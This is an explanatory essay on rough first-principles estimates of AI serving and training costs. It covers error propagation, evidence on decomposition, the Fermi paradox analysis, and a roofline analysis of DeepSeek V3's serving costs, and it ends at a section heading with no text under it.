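# Rough estimates of frontier AI economics: how they work, when they are good enough, and how they mislead

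## What is hidden about AI costs, and what a rough estimate is

Companies that build large language models charge for their use by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They publish these prices but rarely disclose what a token costs them to produce, how large the model is, or what they spent on building it. Outsiders calculate those figures from chip speeds, rental prices and other public quantities. The result is a first-principles estimate, a figure worked out from basic quantities instead of taken from a company's accounts.

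An outsider typically starts from a product page, such as the one for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest models on the market. It lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million tokens of output (the text the model writes). A 75,000-word novel is about 100,000 tokens, so a customer would pay about $4 for the model to write one. The price doesn't show whether producing that text costs Anthropic $3.50 or 20 cents. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for the previous version, Fable 5.1, but an outsider can't tell whether the 20% cut reflects cheaper production or a smaller profit on each token. The model's size is just as hard to infer.

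In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Reiner Pope*, a long blackboard lecture on questions of this kind. Pope is chief executive of MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips, and previously worked on software efficiency, compilers and AI chip architecture at Google. At the start, Patel disclosed an angel investment in MatX, which he called unrelated to the episode. The connection is relevant, but Pope writes out the equations, so anyone who distrusts a number can replace it and redo the calculation.

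### What outsiders can see

Chip makers publish how fast their chips calculate and read from memory, and cloud companies quote hourly rental rates. Pope uses "$2/hour per GPU or something like that" (GPUs are the chips on which most companies run their models). Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone may download. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its V3 model, so outsiders know its size and can time it on rented chips. That gives a fair idea of what a similar model would cost to run, but not of how similar the closed models are.

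Financial accounts have become available only recently, and only for some AI companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed financial documents when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic's 2025 results, the research group Epoch AI had to rely on figures that the news site The Information had obtained. Anthropic then filed a prospectus for its own share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the prospectus the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company.

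The prospectus gives some figures that outsiders had been estimating for years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, the industry's word for computing capacity. The company calls the ratio of the two, 2.08, its "compute efficiency". But this ratio covers the whole company, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate the cost of one Fable token.

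More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly object that the company does not disclose how much it pays each of them or earns through each. The price of an hour on a chip also varies with the contract. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $16,956 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year ones. An outsider who assumes $2 an hour is therefore picking one value from a range, even for a single company in a single quarter.

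AI companies usually keep secret the size of a model, its traffic (how many tokens customers send and receive), the share of their chips' theoretical speed that they achieve, and the amount of text used in training. Pope has worked in the industry for years but still lacks these figures. Companies do not report model traffic, Pope told Patel, "so we have to guess there". To estimate the size of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, Pope asked whether Patel had heard the latest rumours, and then settled on something like a hundred billion active parameters, "maybe a bit larger".

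### How a model uses chips, and the terms for it

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that its developer adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for a given token. Both counts affect cost, because the active parameters determine how much arithmetic the chips do per token and the total determines how much memory the model fills.

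A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and chip makers state speed in FLOP per second. Serving, also known as inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. It takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or about 74 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek V3. Training, which sets the parameters, takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, because after each forward pass the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how every parameter should change. A developer pays for a training run once, but serving costs grow with every customer. Chips do not sustain their theoretical speed in either case, and utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve in practice.

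Chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory before calculating with them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read. By Pope's figures, a chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation has about 288 gigabytes of memory and reads about 20 terabytes a second, so reading its whole memory once takes roughly 15 milliseconds. This takes the same time whether the chip uses the parameters for one customer or for two thousand. Companies therefore group many requests into a batch and process them together in one pass. Pope told Patel that serving customers without batching can be a thousand times worse economically.

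Each request goes through two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens at once. During decode, it produces the output tokens one at a time, with another pass through the model for each. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so to avoid reprocessing them, the chips store a record of them, called the KV cache (for "key-value"), and reread it at every step. Customers in a batch share the model's parameters, but each conversation has its own KV cache, so a long conversation is expensive to continue no matter how many other people are using the same chips.

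Anthropic's price list has the same divisions. Output costs five times as much as input. A "cache read", where the system reuses input it has already processed and stored, costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. A fast mode costs twice as much and delivers tokens up to two and a half times as quickly. If a company prices close to its costs, outsiders can learn something about those costs from differences like these.

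The last term, gross margin, is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. For 2025, The Information reported a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic on revenue of $4.5 billion. The direct cost was therefore 60% of revenue, so Epoch AI puts Anthropic's serving compute for that year at $2.7 billion. This figure excludes the cost of training new models, which the same reporting put at $4.1 billion. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion over the year (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). A company can therefore earn a healthy margin on each token and still make a large loss, and an estimate of one is little guide to the other.

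### Fermi problems

Scientists have long made rough calculations like this, often called Fermi estimates after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for getting close to the right value from very little data. The best-known practice question is how many piano tuners work in a large city. OpenStax's physics textbook chapter *Estimates and Fermi Calculations* instead estimates the mass of the Earth's oceans, which is useful for practice because the answer is easy to look up.

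Mass is density times volume, and the volume of the oceans is roughly their surface area times their average depth.

- **Area.** The Earth is about 10⁷ metres across. A sphere of that diameter has a surface of π × (10⁷)², or about 3 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Most of it is water, so the calculation treats all of it as water.
- **Depth.** The deepest points lie around 10 kilometres down, and depths of more than 1 kilometre are common. Between these bounds OpenStax takes the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is about 3 kilometres.
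- **Mass.** The volume is then 9 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. A cubic metre of water weighs about 1,000 kilograms, which makes 9 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or 10²¹ in round numbers.

OpenStax searched the web for the mass of the oceans and found 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, about 1.6 times its own estimate. That is close for such a short calculation, but partly by luck. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, and rounding that down to 10,000 shrinks the surface by nearly 40%. Water covers only about 71% of the globe, so treating all of it as sea enlarges the area by about 40%. These two errors nearly cancel, but a different pair of shortcuts could have pushed the answer in the same direction.

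OpenStax also recommends keeping only one significant figure throughout. The aim is usually to get the right order of magnitude, meaning the right factor of ten, and more digits would only make the arithmetic harder. The forum LessWrong similarly defines a Fermi estimate as one that should come within about one order of magnitude of the truth and take little time or research to make.

A factor of ten is a loose standard, and many estimates do better. An estimate's error factor is the number F such that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by F and the estimate multiplied by F. "Probably" means with a 90% chance, unless otherwise stated. If Pope's figure of 100 billion active parameters had an error factor of 3, the true number would probably lie between about 33 billion and 300 billion. A ratio suits quantities like this better than a plus-or-minus range, because "100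 billion, plus or minus 200 billion" would allow a model of negative size.

The bounding trick from the ocean problem also gives an error factor. Someone who is 90% sure that a value lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U can use the geometric mean of the bounds as the estimate, with an error factor of √(U/L). For an average depth between 1 and 10 kilometres, the error factor is √10, or about 3.2. Engineers often express the same idea less formally. When Patel asked how long data takes to travel from one rack of chips to the next, Pope said it was probably a few milliseconds but "could be off by an order of magnitude". If we take this as 3 milliseconds with an error factor of 10, the range is 0.3 to 30 milliseconds.

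### Guesses, forecasts and measurements

OpenStax insists that estimating "does not mean guessing a number or a formula at random". The difference lies in the working. Someone who announces that the oceans weigh 10²¹ kilograms and gives no reason may be right, but a critic has nothing to correct. With the calculation on the table, the critic can replace the depth of 3 kilometres with a surveyed value and get a better answer in a few seconds. The same holds for AI costs. A bare rumour about the size of a model is worth as much as its unknown origin, whereas an estimate shows which input to argue about. (An estimate may well contain guesses. Pope's traffic figure is one, and Pope labels it as such.)

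Estimating what a Fable token costs today is different from forecasting next year's prices, because today's cost is already a fact that somebody at Anthropic could presumably look up. The distinction is not always sharp. The 2025 figures that Epoch AI used were company projections from December of that year, so they were technically forecasts, but Epoch AI expected them to be close to the final result because the year was almost over.

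A measurement comes from observing a quantity directly, for example by timing an open-weight model on a rented chip or adding up a company's invoices. Anthropic's $5.6 billion of quarterly compute spending is a measurement. It still depends on what accountants choose to count, and Rijo notes that the interim statements for 2026 are unaudited. But it is better evidence than any outsider's calculation of the same quantity, and where such figures exist, they are the obvious way to test those calculations.

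### Pope's advice

About an hour and a half into the lecture, Pope estimated how much text goes into training a frontier model by assuming that a company spends about as much on training as on serving. Several of the inputs were guesses. Patel thought it "wild" that anyone could reach such numbers from first principles, even if they were off by 50%. Pope replied that "you should just approximate everywhere, because there are big error bars on this", meaning that the true value probably lies somewhere within a wide range. He added that it was "kind of empowering to just set A equal to B" and work out the rest.

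Pope's advice sounds backwards at first, because large errors are normally a reason to take more care, not less. Pope did not defend the remark, so two questions remain: why someone should approximate every input, even those that an hour of research would determine accurately, and when the resulting estimate is good enough to rely on.

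## Splitting a quantity into factors, and how the errors combine

Most first-principles estimates of AI costs are products of several numbers. The cost of a training run, for example, is

cost = 6 × active parameters × training tokens × price per chip-second ÷ (chip speed × utilisation)

where the 6 stands for the six FLOP that training takes per active parameter per token. An outsider has to supply the other five numbers and will get each of them somewhat wrong. Whether Pope's advice to approximate every input is sound depends on how those five errors combine.

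### Errors on a logarithmic scale

Suppose the outsider sets the number of active parameters at twice its true value and the number of training tokens at half. The product is still right, because 2 × ½ = 1. This is hard to see in percentages, since one figure is 100% too high and the other 50% too low. It is easier to see if we measure each error as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value. The errors are then ln 2 = 0.69 and ln ½ = −0.69, which sum to zero. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the error in a product is the sum of the errors in its factors. An error in a divisor, such as utilisation, is subtracted.

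Call these logarithmic errors ε₁, ε₂ and so on. To find the typical size of their sum, square it. The square contains ε₁², ε₂² and the rest, plus cross terms such as 2ε₁ε₂. Now suppose that the errors are independent, meaning that the error in one input gives no hint about the error in another, and that they centre on zero. The cross terms then average out to nothing, and only the squares remain. In statistical language, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances: σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

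An error factor F describes a 90% range. On a bell curve, 90% of the values lie within 1.645σ of the centre, so ln F = 1.645σ. Every ln F is the same multiple of its σ, so error factors follow the same rule:

ln F(total) = √[(ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + …]

The variances of independent errors add whatever the shape of the distributions, but the figure of 1.645 assumes a bell curve on the logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution). The product of many independent factors tends towards that shape, though a single very uncertain factor can keep the product from getting close to it.

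If all five inputs to the training cost are good to a factor of 2, each (ln 2)² is 0.48. The five add up to 2.40, the square root of that is 1.55, and e^1.55 is about 4.7, so the cost estimate is good to a factor of about 4.7. (When all n inputs have the same error factor F, the combined factor is F^√n, here 2^√5.) The worst case is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, but to be that far off, the outsider would normally have to miss on all five inputs in directions that push the cost the same way. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the chance of missing by a factor of 32 or more is about 1 in 4,000.

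An input that is squared in the formula needs extra care because its error counts twice, as the error from rounding the Earth's diameter did in OpenStax's ocean estimate.

### Why the worst input dominates

If an estimate multiplies an input known to within a factor of 3 by one known to within 10%, the squared logarithms of the two error factors are 1.207 and 0.009, and the product is known to within a factor of 3.01. Spending a week determining the second input perfectly would reduce that factor only to 3.

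The same arithmetic shows which inputs to the training-cost formula are most worth researching. The error factors below are only illustrative, but their order is realistic because chip makers publish speeds, while developers keep model sizes secret.

| Input | Error factor | (ln F)² | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3 | 1.21 | 60% |
| Training tokens | 2 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Utilisation | 1.5 | 0.16 | 8% |
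| Rental price | 1.5 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Chip speed | 1.1 | 0.01 | under 1% |

The total is 2.03, which gives an error factor of about 4.2. Perfect knowledge of the last three inputs would reduce the error factor only to 3.7. Narrowing the uncertainty in the number of active parameters from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would reduce it to 2.7, even if nothing else improved.

This is the justification that Pope did not give. When one input is bad, taking more care with the others barely improves the answer, and neither does keeping extra digits. Rounding to one significant figure, as OpenStax recommends, changes a number by a factor of just under 1.5 at most (1.49 becomes 1). Even treated as an error factor of 1.5, this raises an existing factor of 3 to only about 3.2. But the advice depends on having a bad input. If all five numbers are known to within 5%, rounding each to one digit may make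 the error in the answer several times larger.

### Where the rule fails

An outsider who pictures last year's model will probably set both the parameter count and the amount of training text too low. These errors are correlated, so they don't tend to partly cancel as independent errors do. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives an example in which two components are each 20% too high, making the product 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The rule for independent errors would give about 29%.

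With more inputs the damage grows quickly. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect agreement. For n inputs with the same error factor F and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the total is F raised to the power √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). Five inputs good to a factor of 2 then give:

| Correlation between errors | Error factor of the product |
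|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 32 |

A correlation as weak as 0.2 can go unnoticed, but it nearly doubles the error factor. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

Correlated errors can also cancel. An outsider who knows a run's total FLOP might estimate the training tokens by dividing by a guessed parameter count. If that guess is too high, the token estimate is too low by the same ratio, and the estimated cost of the run is unaffected because it depends on the product of the two.

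When quantities add, the size of each error in dollars matters more than its percentage. Say that chips cost 100, give or take 10, and electricity costs about 5 but could cost anything from 2.5 to 10. The total is about 105, give or take 11. Electricity is much less certain in relative terms, but it adds little to the total error because it is small. It would matter if its range reached 200. When similar terms have independent errors, the percentage error of their sum is also smaller than that of each term. Ten data centres that each cost 100, give or take 30, cost 1,000 in total, give or take 95, so the uncertainty falls from 30% to less than 10%. If the same wrong chip price went into all ten estimates, however, the total is still uncertain by 30%.

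**Maxima.** Sometimes two jobs run side by side and the result has to wait for the slower one. If one job clearly takes longer, only its error matters. If the two estimates are close, using the larger one as the total will give too low a figure more often than not. Suppose each job takes 10 milliseconds by the best estimate, with an error factor of 2. The total will be less than 10 milliseconds only if both jobs turn out faster than expected, which has a one in four chance. The median time for the slower job is about 12.6 milliseconds.

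**Differences.** Subtraction is the operation most likely to mislead. Suppose a company has a known revenue of 100 and an estimated cost of 90. If the cost is uncertain by 20%, or 18 either way, the profit is 10 plus or minus 18, which could mean anything from a loss of 8 to a profit of 28. The cost estimate is quite good by the standards of this field, but it is too uncertain to show whether the company makes money. If the revenue is also uncertain by 20%, independently of the cost, the range widens to plus or minus 27. An error factor can't describe such a result, because multiplying or dividing a profit by a positive number never gives a loss. Estimating an AI company's profit margin from separate figures for revenue and cost runs into the same problem.

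When subtracting cost from revenue, it helps if the errors move together. Suppose the outsider is unsure of both figures only because they don't know how many tokens the company sells. If they overestimate that number by 20%, revenue and cost are both 20% too high, and the estimated profit is still a tenth of revenue. It's then safer to estimate the profit per token and multiply by the number of tokens than to estimate two large totals and subtract.

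For formulas that mix these operations, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty of the estimate. The method can handle sums, maxima and correlated inputs, but the analyst still has to choose the ranges and correlations.

### Mean and median

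An estimate in the middle of its range is a median, meaning the truth is as likely to lie above it as below. The mean is higher than the median when the estimate is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by the same factor. If a cost is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, the median is 10 and the mean is 37.

For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). To see why, let x be the logarithmic error. Averaging e^x over a bell curve means weighting each value by e^(−x²/2σ²), and the combined exponent can be rearranged:

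x − x²/2σ² = σ²/2 − (x − σ²)²/2σ²

The second term on the right is the same bell curve shifted by σ². Shifting a curve doesn't change its area, so only the constant factor e^(σ²/2) remains.

With an error factor of 2, σ is 0.42 and the mean is 9% above the median. With a factor of 3, the mean is 25% above the median. With a factor of 10, σ is 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median, and with a factor of 100 the mean is about 50 times the median.

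Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a rival's training run probably cost more or less than their own needs the median. Someone budgeting for a hundred projects, with independent errors in their costs, needs the mean, because a few very expensive projects will make up much of the bill. A point estimate given without a range could be either, and people who multiply point estimates from different sources often mix the two.

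Even a correct mean can mislead badly. The clearest demonstration comes from astronomy, and from a question that Fermi himself asked.

### The Fermi paradox

In 1950, Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has found a trace of one. The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate the number of civilisations. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and becomes detectable, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

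Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes largely from multiplying point estimates. In their toy example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The natural point estimate for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it contains none is only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

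When they instead drew each factor at random from its range in a Monte Carlo simulation, 21.45% of the galaxies came out empty. The average is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for much of that average, and the median expected number of stars with intelligent life is only about 9. A few low draws among the nine factors are enough to make life so rare that a galaxy probably has none.

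Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation itself. They first drew a value for each factor at random from those other researchers had published, and multiplied the values together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median 100, but in 30% of the draws the expected number was below one. They then set their own ranges for the factors, such as 100 years to 10 billion years for the lifetime of a civilisation. With these ranges the mean was 27 million and the median 0.32, and there was a 52% chance that the expected number was below one, so it would not be surprising if we were alone in the galaxy.

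Using medians would not have avoided the problem. Multiplying the medians of Sandberg and colleagues' seven distributions gives about 2,000 civilisations, thousands of times the true median of 0.32. Multiplying medians reliably gives the median of the product only when the uncertainty in each factor is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and here one factor is very lopsided. The fraction of habitable planets on which life appears can't exceed 1, but it could be extremely small. Sandberg and colleagues gave the underlying rate at which life starts a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The square-root rule for error factors would fail here for the same reason.

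That width is the most questionable part of the argument. Sandberg and colleagues chose it by their own judgement, arguing that the rate may depend exponentially on the size of the molecular step the first life required, so that modest uncertainty about the step becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. But raising the typical rate ten-billion-fold makes little difference to the conclusion, because the range extends so much further down. A reader who rejects their ranges still has the 30% from published values, which is far from negligible. They also treat the seven factors as uncorrelated in the main model, and report only modest effects in the two cases of correlation they checked.

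The uncertainties in AI costs are far smaller, but the same mistake is just as easy to make. If the training-cost formula gives $500 million with an error factor of 4.2, there is about a one in five chance that the run cost more than $1 billion, so it would be wrong to conclude that it cost less.

### Does splitting help?

The square-root rule suggests that splitting a quantity into factors isn't always a good idea. Five factors that are each good to within a factor of 2 give a product good to within a factor of 4.7, so a person whose direct guess would be good to within a factor of 3 would do better to guess directly. Splitting helps if the parts are enough easier to judge than the whole to make up for the error added by having more of them.

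Psychologists have tested this on quantities with known answers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave up to five problems to 151 students at the Wharton School. Half the students in each class, chosen at random, estimated the answer directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, from which the researchers calculated an estimate. For the weight of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969, the questions included the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day and how many cigarettes make a pound. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

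For tobacco, the median error in the first group of students was a factor of 103 for direct guesses and 2.1 for split ones. Splitting reduced the error less in the second group, from 18 to 7.4, and in the third, from 9 to 5.7. It made almost no difference for the number of families in the country, which students could already guess to within a factor of about 1.4. Splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one.

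One of the problems asked how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but MacGregor and Armstrong later pointed out that the 1975 article had misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and that other papers had repeated the error without question. Apparently nobody had divided 66.5 billion by the roughly five million people in the area, which gives some 13,000 handwritten cards per person.

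In *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) gave people different amounts of help with 16 questions, such as how many people work in American hospitals. One group got a complete list of parts and instructions for combining them, and another got only the parts. Two more groups listed relevant factors themselves, and one of these also estimated each factor. The last group got no help. Answers were generally more accurate when people had more structure, and they also agreed more closely.

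MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed these data by problem difficulty and found that splitting reduced error on the harder problems but increased it on the easier ones. On six problems with answers of more than seven digits, about which people disagreed widely, the typical error fell from 99 to 3 with a full recipe. On five problems with smaller answers, about which people agreed closely, it rose from 1.8 to 2.3.

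They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon. Each person received either direct or split versions of problems from a set of ten. The table shows the average error (a geometric mean) for each.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
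| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
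| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were too small to rule out chance. Dividing one column by the other, the more natural comparison for errors that are themselves ratios, gives a median improvement of about 4-fold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall improvement as roughly 20-fold, which is the median of the differences between the two columns.

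Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities, and much worse for the number of Argentine immigrants. That calculation used the population of the United States, so people had to multiply about 250 million by very small fractions to reach 2,800. Their estimates of the parts varied as much as direct guesses of the answer did, and the errors were not independent. Hardly anyone knows the size of the world wheat harvest, but people could judge its parts more accurately, and splitting improved the estimate nearly sevenfold. Splitting doesn't help with every large quantity, though. The circulation of *TV Guide* ran to eight digits, but the parts were no easier to estimate.

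The number of digits is a crude guide to when splitting helps. As MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge, changing a distance from miles to inches makes the number larger without making the distance any less familiar. The conditions that also follow from the square-root rule are more useful: the whole should be hard to guess, the parts should be easier, and their errors should not be in the same direction.

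The participants in these experiments had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst estimating AI costs can look up a chip's speed or a country's population, so splitting should help the analyst more. But researchers wrote the participants' recipes, and analysts have to devise their own, which should make splitting less helpful. In a test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 people who split two problems for themselves did worse on both than 11 others who were given a recipe, though the test was too small to prove much. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people could learn to construct complete and useful recipes for checking a figure, but that wrong facts could seriously bias the result.

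Splitting works well for estimating the FLOP in a frontier training run. Nobody has an intuition for a total with more than 20 digits, but people in the industry do at least discuss parameter counts and training tokens. Utilisation is a poorer candidate for splitting, because it has to lie between 0 and 1 and engineers who have timed similar models already have a fair idea of it. Breaking it down into network delays, idle chips and time spent waiting for memory would replace one decent guess with several worse ones.

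## Estimating the cost of serving a token by leaving terms out

Engineers often leave utilisation out of an estimate. They assume a chip runs at its full theoretical speed, and treat the result as a limit that real systems may approach but can't beat. They call this a roofline analysis, after a graph on which the limits look like the outline of a roof. Pope's lecture begins with one. Pope wrote equals signs on the blackboard for convenience, but told Patel to think of each time as "at least this much".

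### One pass through the model

During decode, each pass through the model adds one token to every conversation in the batch. Pope counts only two of the jobs the chips do in a pass: multiplying by the parameters, and reading the parameters and the KV cache from memory.

compute time = 2 × batch × active parameters ÷ chip speed

memory time = (bytes per parameter × total parameters + batch × context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

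The context length is the number of earlier tokens in each conversation. Memory time depends on the total parameters, even though each token uses only the active ones, because the tokens in a large batch use different parameters and the chips end up reading nearly all of them. (The study cards that Patel published with the lecture omit the 2 and the bytes per parameter. These cancel in the batch-size calculation below if each parameter takes two bytes.)

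A chip can read the next parameters while it calculates with the current ones, so a pass takes at least as long as the slower of the two jobs. If the chip couldn't overlap them at all, the pass would take the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the longer one. Assuming perfect overlap therefore makes the estimate too low by at most a factor of 2.

To get the cost per token, multiply the time by the rental price and divide by the batch:

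cost per token ≥ price per chip-second × the larger of compute time and memory time ÷ batch

The number of chips cancels out, because ten chips have ten times the speed and bandwidth of one but cost ten times as much to rent.

A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek V3, needs 74 billion FLOP for each token. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes 74 microseconds to do them. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, or about $0.00056 a second, the arithmetic for a million tokens costs 4.1 cents. This compute floor can be calculated without knowing the batch size, the context length or the memory.

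### How large the batch has to be

Of the costs in the formula, only that of reading the parameters falls as more users share a batch. Cost per token therefore drops steeply as the batch grows and then levels off. To find roughly where, Pope ignores the cache and sets the time for reading the parameters equal to the time for the arithmetic:

bytes per parameter × total parameters ÷ bandwidth = 2 × batch × active parameters ÷ chip speed

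Solving for the batch gives

batch = (bytes per parameter ÷ 2) × (chip speed ÷ bandwidth) × (total ÷ active parameters)

With 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes two bytes and the first factor is 1. Nvidia's H100 chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second at this precision and reads 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the second factor is about 300. For the newer B200, imec's *What is your GPU* gives about 280. Switching to 8-bit numbers halves the first factor and doubles the second, so their product stays the same. The break-even batch is therefore about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters, regardless of the model's size.

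Pope's example for DeepSeek uses the wrong number of active experts. Models like V3 divide most of their parameters into groups called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Pope assumed 32 active experts out of 256, which makes the ratio of total to active parameters 8 and the batch 2,400. V3 picks only 8 of 256, according to DeepSeek's description of its service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The ratio is still lower than 256/8, or 32, because all tokens share some parameters, such as those used for attention (the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens). Edward Yang's *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture* counts 671.03 billion parameters in total and 36.63 billion active ones, which makes the ratio 18.3 and the break-even batch about 5,500.

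Pope advises doubling or tripling the result because real chips don't reach the peak performance that a roofline model assumes. DeepSeek's published averages imply a batch of about 12,700 conversations on each group of 144 chips, 2.3 times the corrected figure.

**A single user.** With a batch of one, nobody shares the cost of reading the parameters. If the chips read all 671 billion at two bytes each, that takes 0.41 chip-seconds per token and costs about $226 per million tokens, or 5,500 times the compute floor. This penalty is the same number as the break-even batch. But a single token needs only 37 billion parameters, and the chips can skip the rest. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, corrects for this. If each token picks one expert in s, independently and at random, a batch of B tokens uses a share of the experts equal to

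1 − (1 − 1/s)^B

For V3, s is 32. One token uses 3% of the experts, but a batch of 100 uses 96%, so the correction matters only for small batches. It reduces the cost of serving a lone user to about $12 per million tokens, 300 times the floor. Pope's "thousand times" lies between this multiple and the uncorrected one, and is reasonable as an order of magnitude.

Pope told Patel that a pass commonly takes about 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. Providers start passes on a fixed schedule, whether or not the batch is full. A batch of 2,000 comes to about 128,000 tokens per second, which Pope put at a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models. A batch of 5,500 comes to about 350,000 tokens per second. A large company can easily fill either batch, but a start-up with few customers may not.

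**Long conversations.** Including the cache makes the break-even batch larger. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token of context, according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers. With 1,000 tokens of context, reading the cache takes 21 of the 74 microseconds that the arithmetic needs, and the break-even batch rises to about 7,700. At around 3,500 tokens, reading the cache takes as long as the arithmetic, and no batch is large enough to make arithmetic the bottleneck. (Pope also uses this crossing point to infer the cache size of closed models from their prices.)

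### DeepSeek's reported cost

At the start of March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. It ran both on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Each node of eight chips produced about 14,800 output tokens per second on average. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek also assumed, a node cost $16 an hour and a million output tokens cost 30 cents.

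This is about seven times the compute floor. Both figures use the same rental price, so the difference comes entirely from speed. Each chip produced 1,850 tokens per second, while the floor assumes 13,500.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. It reported 168 billion output tokens for the day, which would occupy 131.4 nodes at 14,800 tokens per second per node. Its 608 billion input tokens would occupy another 95.5 nodes at 73,700 per second. The total of 226.9 nodes nearly matches the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. The speeds therefore appear to be averages over all the nodes in use, including any periods when they were lightly loaded.

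The cost of input was closer to the floor. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 56% of its input tokens. If the whole input cost is assigned to the remaining 44%, it comes to about 14 cents per million tokens, or 3.4 times the floor. Prefill processes many tokens each time the parameters are read, so the chips spend less time waiting for memory.

DeepSeek also calculated that it would have earned 545% more than its costs if every token had been billed at R1's list prices. But it cautioned that its actual revenue was substantially lower, according to ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*.

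### The missing terms

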